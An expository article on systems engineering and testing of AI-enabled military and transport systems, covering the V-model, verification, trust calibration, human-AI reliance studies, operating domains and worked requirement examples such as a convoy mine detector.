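# Systems engineering for trustworthy AI-enabled systems: documents, test infrastructure and skills

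## Systems engineering and what changes when a component is learned

Systems engineering is the discipline of turning a need into a working system with many parts. Engineers practise it on aircraft, spacecraft, weapons, railways and cars, where no single specialist can understand the entire design. NASA's *Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* (2019) defines a system as a set of elements that together deliver a needed capability, including people, procedures and buildings as well as hardware and software. According to NASA, a system can do more than its separate parts mainly because of the way they connect.

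Many such systems now contain a learned component, which is a part that engineers trained on data instead of programming rule by rule, such as a camera unit that picks out pedestrians. A system in which AI performs at least one function is an AI-enabled system. Learned components can do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, but they also make mistakes that their makers cannot list in advance. Systems engineering, however, developed around parts whose behaviour engineers could specify, calculate and check. Engineers in defence, aviation and road transport are now adapting the discipline so that people can rely on a system even though one of its components sometimes makes mistakes.

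### The V-model

The usual picture of the process is a V, which Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz presented at a conference in 1991. In *Vee (V) Model (glossary)*, an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), work starts with the users' needs at the upper left, runs down the left arm and up the right, and ends at the upper right with a system that those users have validated.

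A requirement states a need precisely enough to check. For example, a driver needs to be able to stop a car in time, but "in time" is too vague to test. The team therefore writes a requirement for the brakes, here with invented figures: from 100 km/h on a dry, level road, the car shall stop within 50 metres.

One step down the V, the team divides the requirement among components. At 100 km/h the car covers 27.8 metres every second. If the hydraulics take 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, the car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to slow. If the tyres, discs and pads then slow it at 9 metres per second squared, it needs another 42.9 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). The total is 48.4 metres, with 1.6 to spare. So the hydraulics group gets a requirement of 0.2 seconds, the friction group gets 9 metres per second squared, and each can work without knowing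 much about the other. Lower still, the friction group turns its requirement into a pad material, a disc diameter and a drawing, from which someone makes the parts at the bottom of the V.

The right arm goes back up through the same levels. Technicians test a pad on a rig, then the pad, disc and caliper together, then the complete brakes in a car on a track. At the top, ordinary drivers use the car on ordinary roads. Each check on the right corresponds to an item on the left: the rig test to the pad specification, the track test to the 50 metres, and the drivers' use to the original need. Engineers can also trace any drawing back to the need it serves, which they call traceability.

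*Vee Life Cycle Model*, by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, describes how a project freezes each agreed plan, specification and product as a baseline and then changes it only under formal control. Reviewers examine the requirements before detailed design starts, and the finished design before it is released for building. If the factory later changes a part, the team may have to repeat some of the checks. Projects take this care on the left arm of the Vee partly to save money. NASA reproduces a Defense Acquisition University curve on which design accounts for about 15% of a system's lifetime cost but commits about 75% of it. The numbers vary between projects, but a fault found late nearly always costs more to fix.

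### Words for testing and approval

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. A car that stops in 48 metres passes verification if its requirements allow that distance. The same car fails validation if the pedal is so stiff that smaller drivers cannot press it fully. The fault is then in the requirements, which did not account for drivers' leg strength. NASA allows test, analysis, inspection and demonstration for both verification and validation.

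Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the system, to find faults and inform their choices. Operational testing has typical users try the system in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for service. The US Air Force has traditionally kept the two separate, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a US National Academies study on testing AI for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). A design that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. If it passes, the Air Force fields it. Some years later the Air Force declares the system fully operational, and testing and development end.

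Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets a set of rules, such as those for airworthiness. The evidence for it comes from artifacts, which are the documents, models, datasets and records that engineering work produces and others can inspect. The 50-metre requirement, the pad drawing and the track test log are all artifacts. A test bed is a setup for trying a system repeatedly under controlled conditions. It may be a simulation, a physical rig or a mixture, such as a real brake controller wired to a simulated car.

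An integrated product team brings together users, designers, testers, safety specialists and buyers for the life of the product. When someone proposes that a vehicle must stop "within 50 metres", a tester on the team can ask which tyres it will have. Without such a team, the tester may not see the requirement until the design is complete.

### Where a learned component breaks the scheme

Suppose the car now gets automatic emergency braking. A camera films the road ahead, and a neural network trained on many labelled pictures detects whether a pedestrian is in the way. The hydraulics and pads stay the same.

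The fullest official account of what this does to testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which the Pentagon issued in February 2025 for government test teams. It is a statement of expert consensus and not a set of measurements, and Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing on the guidebook, announced a second edition with more on generative AI. The Department gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components:

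- Nobody can reliably predict the model's outputs in practice.
- Small changes in the input can change the output.
- Some models are complex and opaque.
- The parameter spaces have very many dimensions.
- The output depends in complicated ways on the training data.

All five concern machine learning. The Department of Defense considers AI that follows human-written rules, such as an expert system or a grammar checker, "just software", and the usual software tests apply. Autonomy, which means delegating a task to a machine by any technique, is a separate issue that the Department covers in a companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

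The trouble starts on the left arm of the V, with the requirements. The team can write that the car shall detect pedestrians at 50 metres by day and by night, but the network's behaviour comes from the training pictures and the objective function, the numerical score that training optimises. If the pictures include hardly anyone in a wheelchair, the component may miss wheelchair users, and nobody reading the requirements would know. The dataset is in effect part of the specification, and it is always incomplete. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, distinguishes soundness (every example is a legitimate input) from completeness (the examples cover all the inputs that could occur). Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are difficult to collect and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated.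 The chapter calls it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data.

Traceability also suffers. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and in general none of them has a plain meaning in terms of the task. An engineer can use the pad drawing to show where the 9 metres per second squared comes from, but nobody can point to the part of the network that represents "pedestrian, at dusk, in a dark coat". Inspection and analysis, two of NASA's four ways to verify, are therefore much less effective, and engineers have to rely more on testing.

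However, testers have always had to infer how a system behaves under conditions they haven't tested. With the figures above, the car stops in 31.9 metres from 80 km/h and 48.4 metres from 100 km/h. An engineer who measured only those two distances and took the midpoint for 90 km/h would get 40.2 metres, while the formula gives 39.7. The estimate is close because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. According to the Department, comprehensive testing of a system with many possible states is possible because testers can describe the envelope of conditions in which it will work, interpolate between the points they tested, and extrapolate beyond them. Physical systems can also change abruptly, but engineers know where to expect this. For example, aircraft behave oddly near Mach 1, and two-way voice links become much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds.

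The Department writes that for most learned components "no physical or empirical theory exists" that would predict where such jumps lie. A network may detect a pedestrian in one picture and miss the same pedestrian in another that a person could hardly distinguish from the first. Failures can be scattered through the middle of the envelope as well as at its edges, such as in fog or at extreme range. The usual statistical test plans spread their points evenly and assume smooth behaviour in between, so they tend to make a learned component look more predictable than it is. The Department advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and looking for the worst case with adversarial searches that use the result of each test to guide the choice of the next. A failure may also be hard to repeat, since a tester can put the same dummy on the same road and still not recreate the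 same pixels.

Ordinary software can also jump from a correct answer to an absurd one because of one wrong comparison. But a programmer can read the code, find the comparison and test either side of it, whereas a trained network has no such line to find. The Department of Defense's testing office has not been entirely consistent about how difficult comprehensive testing is. Its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says that such testing "has become challenging", which is much milder than infeasible. The milder wording is easier to defend for a small network with a few inputs, but the stronger wording seems right for a camera that delivers millions of pixel values in every frame.

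Finally, a learned component changes routinely after delivery, whereas the V-model treats such a change as an exceptional event with its own paperwork. Engineers train a model, field it, monitor it, collect the cases it handled badly and train it again, and each round produces a new version that somebody has to evaluate. The National Academies expect this cycle to last as long as the model is in use, and conclude that the Air Force's sequence of developmental and then operational testing, which served well for some 70 years, fails for AI. A programme can still freeze its model between releases, which makes each release a fixed configuration, so the Department goes a little far in writing that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past". But the team cannot assume that one version's test results hold for the next, since retraining may alter behaviour anywhere, including in cases that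 the old version got right.

A learned component can fail even when nobody has changed it. Beling (2023), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Systems Engineering Challenge*, described a model that predicts a machine's health from sensor readings, so that its owners know when to service it. The model was 99.7% accurate on the machine as it left the factory. The machine was then successfully repaired, with the same operating characteristics and expected time to failure as before, but the model's accuracy fell to 78%. Adapting the model with new readings from the healthy, repaired machine raised its accuracy to 91% but no further, because the engineers had essentially no readings of the repaired machine in a damaged state. An engineer who checked only the model or only the machine would have missed the problem. Beling gave these figures on slides, without sample sizes, so they illustrate the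 problem but do not measure how common it is.

### An acceptable system with a fallible component

Beling's remedy was to look at the whole system. If 91% is not good enough, the owners might leave the model as it is and change how they maintain the machine, for instance by tightening bolts more evenly or fitting the original maker's parts, so that the sensor readings from a repaired machine are closer to those from a new one.

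The field rests on the idea that a system can behave acceptably even if one of its components sometimes doesn't. Brake designers have long relied on a version of this idea. Cars have two separate hydraulic circuits, so if one leaks, the driver can still brake with the other.

The argument is harder to make with a learned component. If the pedestrian detector handles 30 frames a second and the car is doing 50 km/h, a miss in a single frame delays detection by about half a metre of travel, and the next frame will probably correct it. If misses were scattered at random, even a mediocre detector would make a good emergency brake. But a network that misses a person because of an unusual coat is likely to miss that person in every frame, and then the extra frames don't help. Engineers can plan around leaks because they know roughly how often seals fail and can keep the two circuits apart. The Department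 warns that errors in machine-learning outputs are unpredictable in both timing and size, and do not fit the failure-rate models that reliability engineers use for hardware. A model's worst behaviour sometimes occurs in conditions that the system rarely meets, where the risk is tolerable, and sometimes at the moment that decides the mission. The proposition is therefore a design goal, and for each system somebody has to show that the design achieves it.

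What that takes was the subject of a research competition that the US defence department sponsored in 2024 and 2025. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (2024), an announcement from the Systems Engineering Research Center, a university consortium with Pentagon funding, gives the rule for the student teams: they could do anything "except improve the AI". Meno and Saliba (2025), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, list the three questions behind it:

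1. Which systems engineering activities and artifacts are best suited to building trust in AI-enabled systems?
2. What infrastructure do engineers need in order to validate that trust?
3. Which skills and abilities must an integrated product team have to develop and manage such systems?

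## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The competition's first two questions are how engineers can build trust in an AI-enabled system and how they can validate it. Trust is an attitude of the people around the system, but engineers mostly work on the system itself. People may therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves. They also sometimes rely on a system they distrust, because they have no time to do the job themselves.

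### Attitude, property and behaviour

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. The 2004 review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, *Human Factors*) defines it as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. A driver who watches an automatic brake stop for a foam dummy on a test track has nothing to lose if the brake fails, so her calm shows little about her trust.

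Lee and See place trust between belief and action. A driver knows that the automatic brake has worked for a year, expects it to work tonight, decides to leave it switched on, and leaves it on. The last step is reliance, which an observer can record. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An operator may trust an aid and still not use it if switching it on takes longer than doing the task by hand. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

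Trustworthiness is the property of a system that makes reliance on it justified under stated conditions. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, divides it into three parts:

1. Correctly employed, the system dependably does its job well.
2. Correctly employed, it dependably does nothing undesirable.
3. The people it is meant for dependably employ it correctly.

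The last part is unusual because it makes the users' behaviour a condition of the system's trustworthiness. By this definition, a self-driving car is untrustworthy if it occasionally needs its driver to take over after hours of boredom, because people are very bad at watching a task they take no part in. Tate also mentions that an earlier generation of software for reading mammograms helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinics it raised costs without improving detection.

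Lee and See describe cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The automatic navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Researchers call it misuse when people rely on automation that doesn't merit reliance, and disuse when they reject automation that does.

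Disuse can also kill. When USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. But refusing to use a system is not always disuse. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot who turned off an AI assistant before it could help, during tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Whether that was a mistake depends on how good the assistant was.

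Tate concludes that developers cannot build trust into a system, because different people need different things. A regulator wants assurance, meaning confidence justified by evidence and explicit argument. An operator needs to know when to rely on the system, which takes training and practice as well as a good interface. The public may respond to something else. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This might reassure a nervous traveller, but it would not give a regulator assurance.

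Design still matters a good deal. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024), a report for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, collects incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI and turns them into 53 items for developers to consider. In one incident, a new version of a tool no longer displayed the raw data that users had checked for signals the AI missed. The users were angry, and reasonably so, because they had lost their means of telling when to rely on the tool.

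### Calibration

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs in the current conditions. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. A person whose trust has poor resolution trusts an excellent system only slightly more than a bad one. Specificity means attaching trust to particular functions and moments. A driver whose trust is specific relies on the emergency brake by day, is more careful at dusk, and doesn't take the brake's record as a reason to trust the lane-keeping.

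Engineers also apply the word calibration to a model's stated confidence. A classifier usually attaches a number to each answer, such as "missile launcher, 90%". If the model is well calibrated, nine in ten of its 90% answers are right. A tester can check this by collecting 1,000 such answers. If only 700 are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The tester then repeats the check for answers at 80%, 70% and so on. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If half of all pictures contain a pedestrian, a model that answers "pedestrian, 50%" to every picture is perfectly calibrated but cannot help a car decide when to brake.

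In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, of the US Air Force's intelligence staff, described an experimental target-recognition program that was very poorly calibrated. At first the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. Its developers then gave it data from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, says that on the new data the program was right about 25% of the time, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

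The program presumably reported a confidence of about 90%. If so, about 90 of every 100 identifications should have been right, but only about 25 were. An operator with orders to act on anything above 80% would have acted every time, and been wrong about three times in four. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Poor training data would explain the low accuracy, and probably also why the confidence scores gave no warning of it, since a model's confidence comes from the same training as its answers.

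Simpson, however, gave only round figures and did not say how many images there were. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell which change caused the poor result. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test.

### Asking people and watching them

Trust is an attitude, and the quickest way to measure it is a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with statements about AI. To measure reliance, researchers usually have a person answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and then let them keep or change their answer. Over-reliance (also called automation bias) is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct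 advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice or ignored it.

Kahn and colleagues gave future army officers both a questionnaire and a reliance test. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and classified them as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. In most rounds an adviser then made a recommendation, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made its advice right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from a 2022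 survey experiment that gave the same task to members of the public in nine countries.

Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, a regression that adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and skill predicts that cadets follow the advice in 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing. The regression adjusts for this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

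The questionnaire results barely reflect this gap. On a normalised scale, average trust in AI was 0.61 among the cadets and 0.59 among the civilians, and the regression showed no significant link between a person's attitude to AI and following wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from over-reliance does not prevent under-reliance. The 45% figure is doubtful because only about half the trials had correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of civilian trials, 1,592, is also about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer. In those rounds, a person who kept a correct answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

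The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). For the civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This is encouraging for engineers because it suggests that test evidence can influence people who have learned to look for it. But the adviser was right about half the time however it was described, so the cadets were giving weight to a description that did not reflect its accuracy.

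A survey task in a classroom is also very different from combat. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An older defence experiment had a similar result on test evidence. In 2008, Wang and colleagues gave people a combat identification aid, and those who knew how reliable it was relied on it more than those who did not (described in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*).

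Improving a system can make over-reliance worse. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when needed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers raise a detector's accuracy from 95% to 99%, it will make fewer errors, but users may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

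### What a single score hides

Programme managers would like a measure they can use before anyone operates the system. In the September 2025 MITRE briefing *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki proposed one to the Pentagon's office for developmental testing. It consists of checklists that a test lead completes with the programme's manager and specialists. The checklist for detailed requirements has 14 items, such as whether end users helped write the requirements and whether the team has specified how to monitor the model and decide when to retrain it.

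The answers guide the test plan, which is a sensible use of a checklist. Testers test up to the hardware's limits if the team has defined them, and otherwise test until the hardware fails. But the metric covers how people developed the system, not how it behaves. A team could answer yes to every question and still deliver a model that fails when the camera angle changes. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate their recommendations in pilots, so nobody yet knows whether systems with better answers perform better.

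Their definition of trustworthiness, taken from a glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also narrower than Tate's. It concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, together with privacy, so a pedestrian detector could meet it by keeping its data safe, even if it missed pedestrians.

MITRE's metric is multidimensional and produces a set of recommendations. Reducing it to one number would lose most of what is useful. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each find 90% of the pedestrians in a test where nine in ten pictures show daylight. One finds 90% both by day and at night, while the other finds 98% by day but only 18% at night. A bus company that runs night services could not tell them apart from the total alone. The total also doesn't show how often each detector brakes when nothing is there, which can endanger drivers behind. Tate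 proposes instead to state which claim the evidence must support, for which people, and with how much confidence.

### People with AI against either alone

Another approach is to measure how well the person and the AI perform together, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as an outcome-oriented view. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

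On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were in tasks where people chose between set options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or images, the estimate was positive (0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Relative skill mattered more than the type of task. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

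Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

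Trust that is calibrated only on average isn't enough, because an operator also has to know which cases to doubt. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an operator who knows this accepts its advice 80 times. If she overrules it in exactly the 20 cases where it is wrong, she gets all 100 right. If she chooses the 20 at random, she will on average accept 64 right answers and correct 4 wrong ones, for a total of 68, which is fewer than the 80 she would get right by accepting everything.

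Even experts find it hard to judge how much to rely on AI. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring of Purdue University about an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when its predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Moehring found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, although their own assessments were based on the same X-ray.

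Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found under-reliance in an online fact-checking experiment, where it came more from people's overconfidence in their own judgement than from doubts about the AI. The best policy they found was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. This only works if the AI's confidence figures are sound; with Simpson's target-recognition program, it would have automated the mistakes.

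Few experiments with real people have tested fixed divisions of work. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their combined result (0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiments also predate today's models. If AI now beats people at more of these tasks, the person probably makes the result worse more often than before.

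### Whether explanations help

Many guidelines recommend AI that can explain its outputs, in the hope that people will rely on it more wisely. One item on MITRE's checklist, for example, is whether the requirements give priority to "interpretable and explainable AI models". Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

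Newer experiments suggest that explanations mainly make people follow the AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed predictions more often when given a neutral explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to work less well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But the explanations did not help people catch mistakes. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

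More agreement with the AI may still be an improvement where people rely on it too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, and an earlier experiment in which teams given explanations sometimes deferred blindly to the AI. But with a weapon or an emergency brake, the person in the loop is usually there to catch the AI's errors, and the evidence that explanations help with that is poor.

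Explanations may help more if people can learn the correct answer afterwards. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session with about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Where people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.3), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

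The studies compared also differed in many other ways, and none varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Feedback is also easier to give in a laboratory than in service. Users of a target-recognition system may never learn whether an identification was right, so they would have to practise beforehand on cases with known answers.

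## Requirements, operating conditions and data records

To judge whether an operator relied on a system too much, we need to know how well it should work and under what conditions. Engineers have to write this down. A first attempt may read "the detector shall find mines reliably", which a tester cannot check because it doesn't specify the type of mine, the ground, the light or a numerical target. A contractor could deliver almost anything and claim to have met this requirement.

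Suppose the detector is a camera and a neural network on the lead vehicle of a supply convoy, used to find anti-tank mines lying on unpaved tracks. When it reports a mine, a simple controller stops the vehicle. An operator then looks at the picture and either confirms the mine or orders the vehicle to drive on. The convoy and its figures are invented.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from the car industry, where engineers call it the operational design domain, and the European Union's aviation safety agency now applies it to any AI-based system. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. The first lists parameters with their ranges. For the convoy these might be dry sand or gravel, vegetation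 on at most 10% of the ground, full daylight or low sun, and speeds up to 10 km/h. The second describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, the vehicle throws up more dust at higher speeds, so pictures are rarely clearest at the highest speed.

Whoever writes the domain must also decide how to treat conditions that aren't listed. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the two options in OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM. A restrictive definition puts anything unlisted outside the domain, while a permissive one puts it inside. If nobody thought of snow, the convoy could drive on snowy tracks under a permissive definition but not under a restrictive one. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) sets permissive definitions aside for now. For a mine detector, a restrictive definition is the only sensible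 choice, even though it leaves users with a smaller domain than they would like.

Commanders need the operating domain to decide where to send the vehicle, and testers need it to choose test conditions. It should also stop people from relying on old results when they take a system somewhere new. The Air Force's missile-finding program was in effect outside its domain when it performed badly on data from a second sensor.

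If a requirement contains a percentage, the description of the operating domain needs to state how often conditions occur as well as their limits. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a customer there would get 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but nobody had told them how often each animal occurs. Wiesbrock therefore adds frequencies to the operating domain and proposes that the customer and the developer use the result as a requirements document.

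Even when the frequencies are right, an overall figure can hide a weakness in rare conditions, as with the pedestrian detector that failed at night. The Department of Defense warns that many military systems must work in very rare events, for which representative data will not be sufficient "and may be counterproductive". The convoy's requirement needs both frequencies, to predict the detector's overall performance, and a minimum for each condition.

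The list itself may be wrong. Experts can easily give a range for speed, but Christensen and colleagues consider some connections between parameters almost impossible to define in advance, for instance those that depend on the weather. They propose deriving the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The score of a new condition is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the functions' values at the new condition. If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.8. Conditions that score above a threshold count as inside the domain, and the method shrinks any function that reaches too far into conditions known to lie outside.

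This method has been tried on synthetic data and on a real aviation case. It may reveal dependencies that experts missed, but it can't supply conditions that nobody has recorded, such as snow for a convoy that has never driven in it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest a safety margin around the expected conditions and call the validation of operating domains an open research question.

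### Requirements that a tester can check

The Department advises against setting the required level of performance as finding mines "as well as a human" because this is too ambiguous. The human could be the best mine clearer or an average one, and the comparison could concern typical performance or performance on the worst day.

A detection rate alone is also an inadequate requirement. The Department gives the hypothetical example of a chemical agent detector whose contractor is rewarded for a high probability of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, and false alarms may increase until the detector is unusable. The Department suggests that developers train several trial versions with different penalties for the two kinds of error, to show which combinations of error rates are possible. Developers can't choose between these versions on their own, because the right balance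 depends on the mission.

For the convoy, the required detection rate can be derived from the risk the commander will accept. If one convoy in five meets a mine and the commander accepts one mine strike per 100 convoys, the detector and operator together may miss 5% of mines (0.01 divided by 0.2). Some of these misses will be correct alarms that the operator dismisses. If operators wrongly dismiss 1% of correct alarms, the detector must find 96% of mines, since 0.96 × 0.99 is just over 0.95.

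False alarms delay the convoy. If the route is 20 km long, each check takes two minutes and the commander accepts a 20-minute delay, the convoy can stop for at most ten false alarms, or one every 2 km on average.

The vehicle also needs room to stop. At 10 km/h it covers 2.8 metres per second. Half a second passes before the brakes bite, which uses up 1.4 metres, and braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 1.3. An alarm at 5 metres therefore leaves 2.3 metres between the vehicle and the mine. The requirement now reads:

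> On dry sand or gravel tracks with at most 10% vegetation, in full daylight or low sun, at speeds up to 10 km/h, the detector shall report at least 96% of surface-laid anti-tank mines of the five listed types while they are at least 5 metres ahead. It shall give no more than one false alarm per 2 km. Tests shall show both figures with 95% confidence for each of the four combinations of ground and light.

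The confidence level means that a detector that falls short of the requirement should have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. If errors are independent, one suitable test for each combination requires the detector to find all of 74 separately placed mines and raise at most four false alarms in 20 km of driving. Testing every combination takes 296 mines and 80 km of driving. Anyone who finds this too expensive can dispute a specific number, such as the accepted rate of mine strikes.

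Aviation engineers derive requirements in a similar way, and sometimes continue down to the single picture. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the software confirms a sign if at least six of them show one. A sign therefore goes unreported only if the network misses it in seven or more images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, the chance of this is

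P = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The limit of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to a p of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which P is about 1 in 20,000. So a network that misses a sign in every tenth image would be good enough.

The formula treats the images as independent trials, but misses tend to repeat from frame to frame, as with the pedestrian in the unusual coat. In the extreme case where the images always fail together, the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate. The convoy's requirement avoids this problem because it counts mines rather than images. Pai's derivation also covers only missed signs, not false alarms.

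### Requirements about trust

The 1% limit on wrongly dismissed alarms is a trust requirement that a tester can check by observation. "Operators shall trust the detector" would be a bad substitute, because an operator who accepts every alarm without looking would satisfy it. The convoy also needs a limit on the opposite mistake, for example that operators shall recognise at least 80% of false alarms within two minutes. To meet both requirements, operators must be able to tell real alarms from false ones.

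Testing this requires typical operators to judge a mix of correct and false alarms. Some sessions should come at the end of a long shift, because the Department wants human monitoring to remain effective under high workload, fatigue and boredom. If the operators fail, the team can redesign the display, train them differently or select other operators.

Larwood and colleagues offer a way to find such requirements early. They diagram the steps that the person and the machine each take, mark every point where information passes between them, and ask how each exchange could go wrong. Their example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Its recommendation might change too often or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, a controller might ignore the AI or accept its advice without understanding it. For the convoy, this suggests that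 an alarm should stay on the screen, with its picture, until the operator clears it. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but do not test whether it reduces errors.

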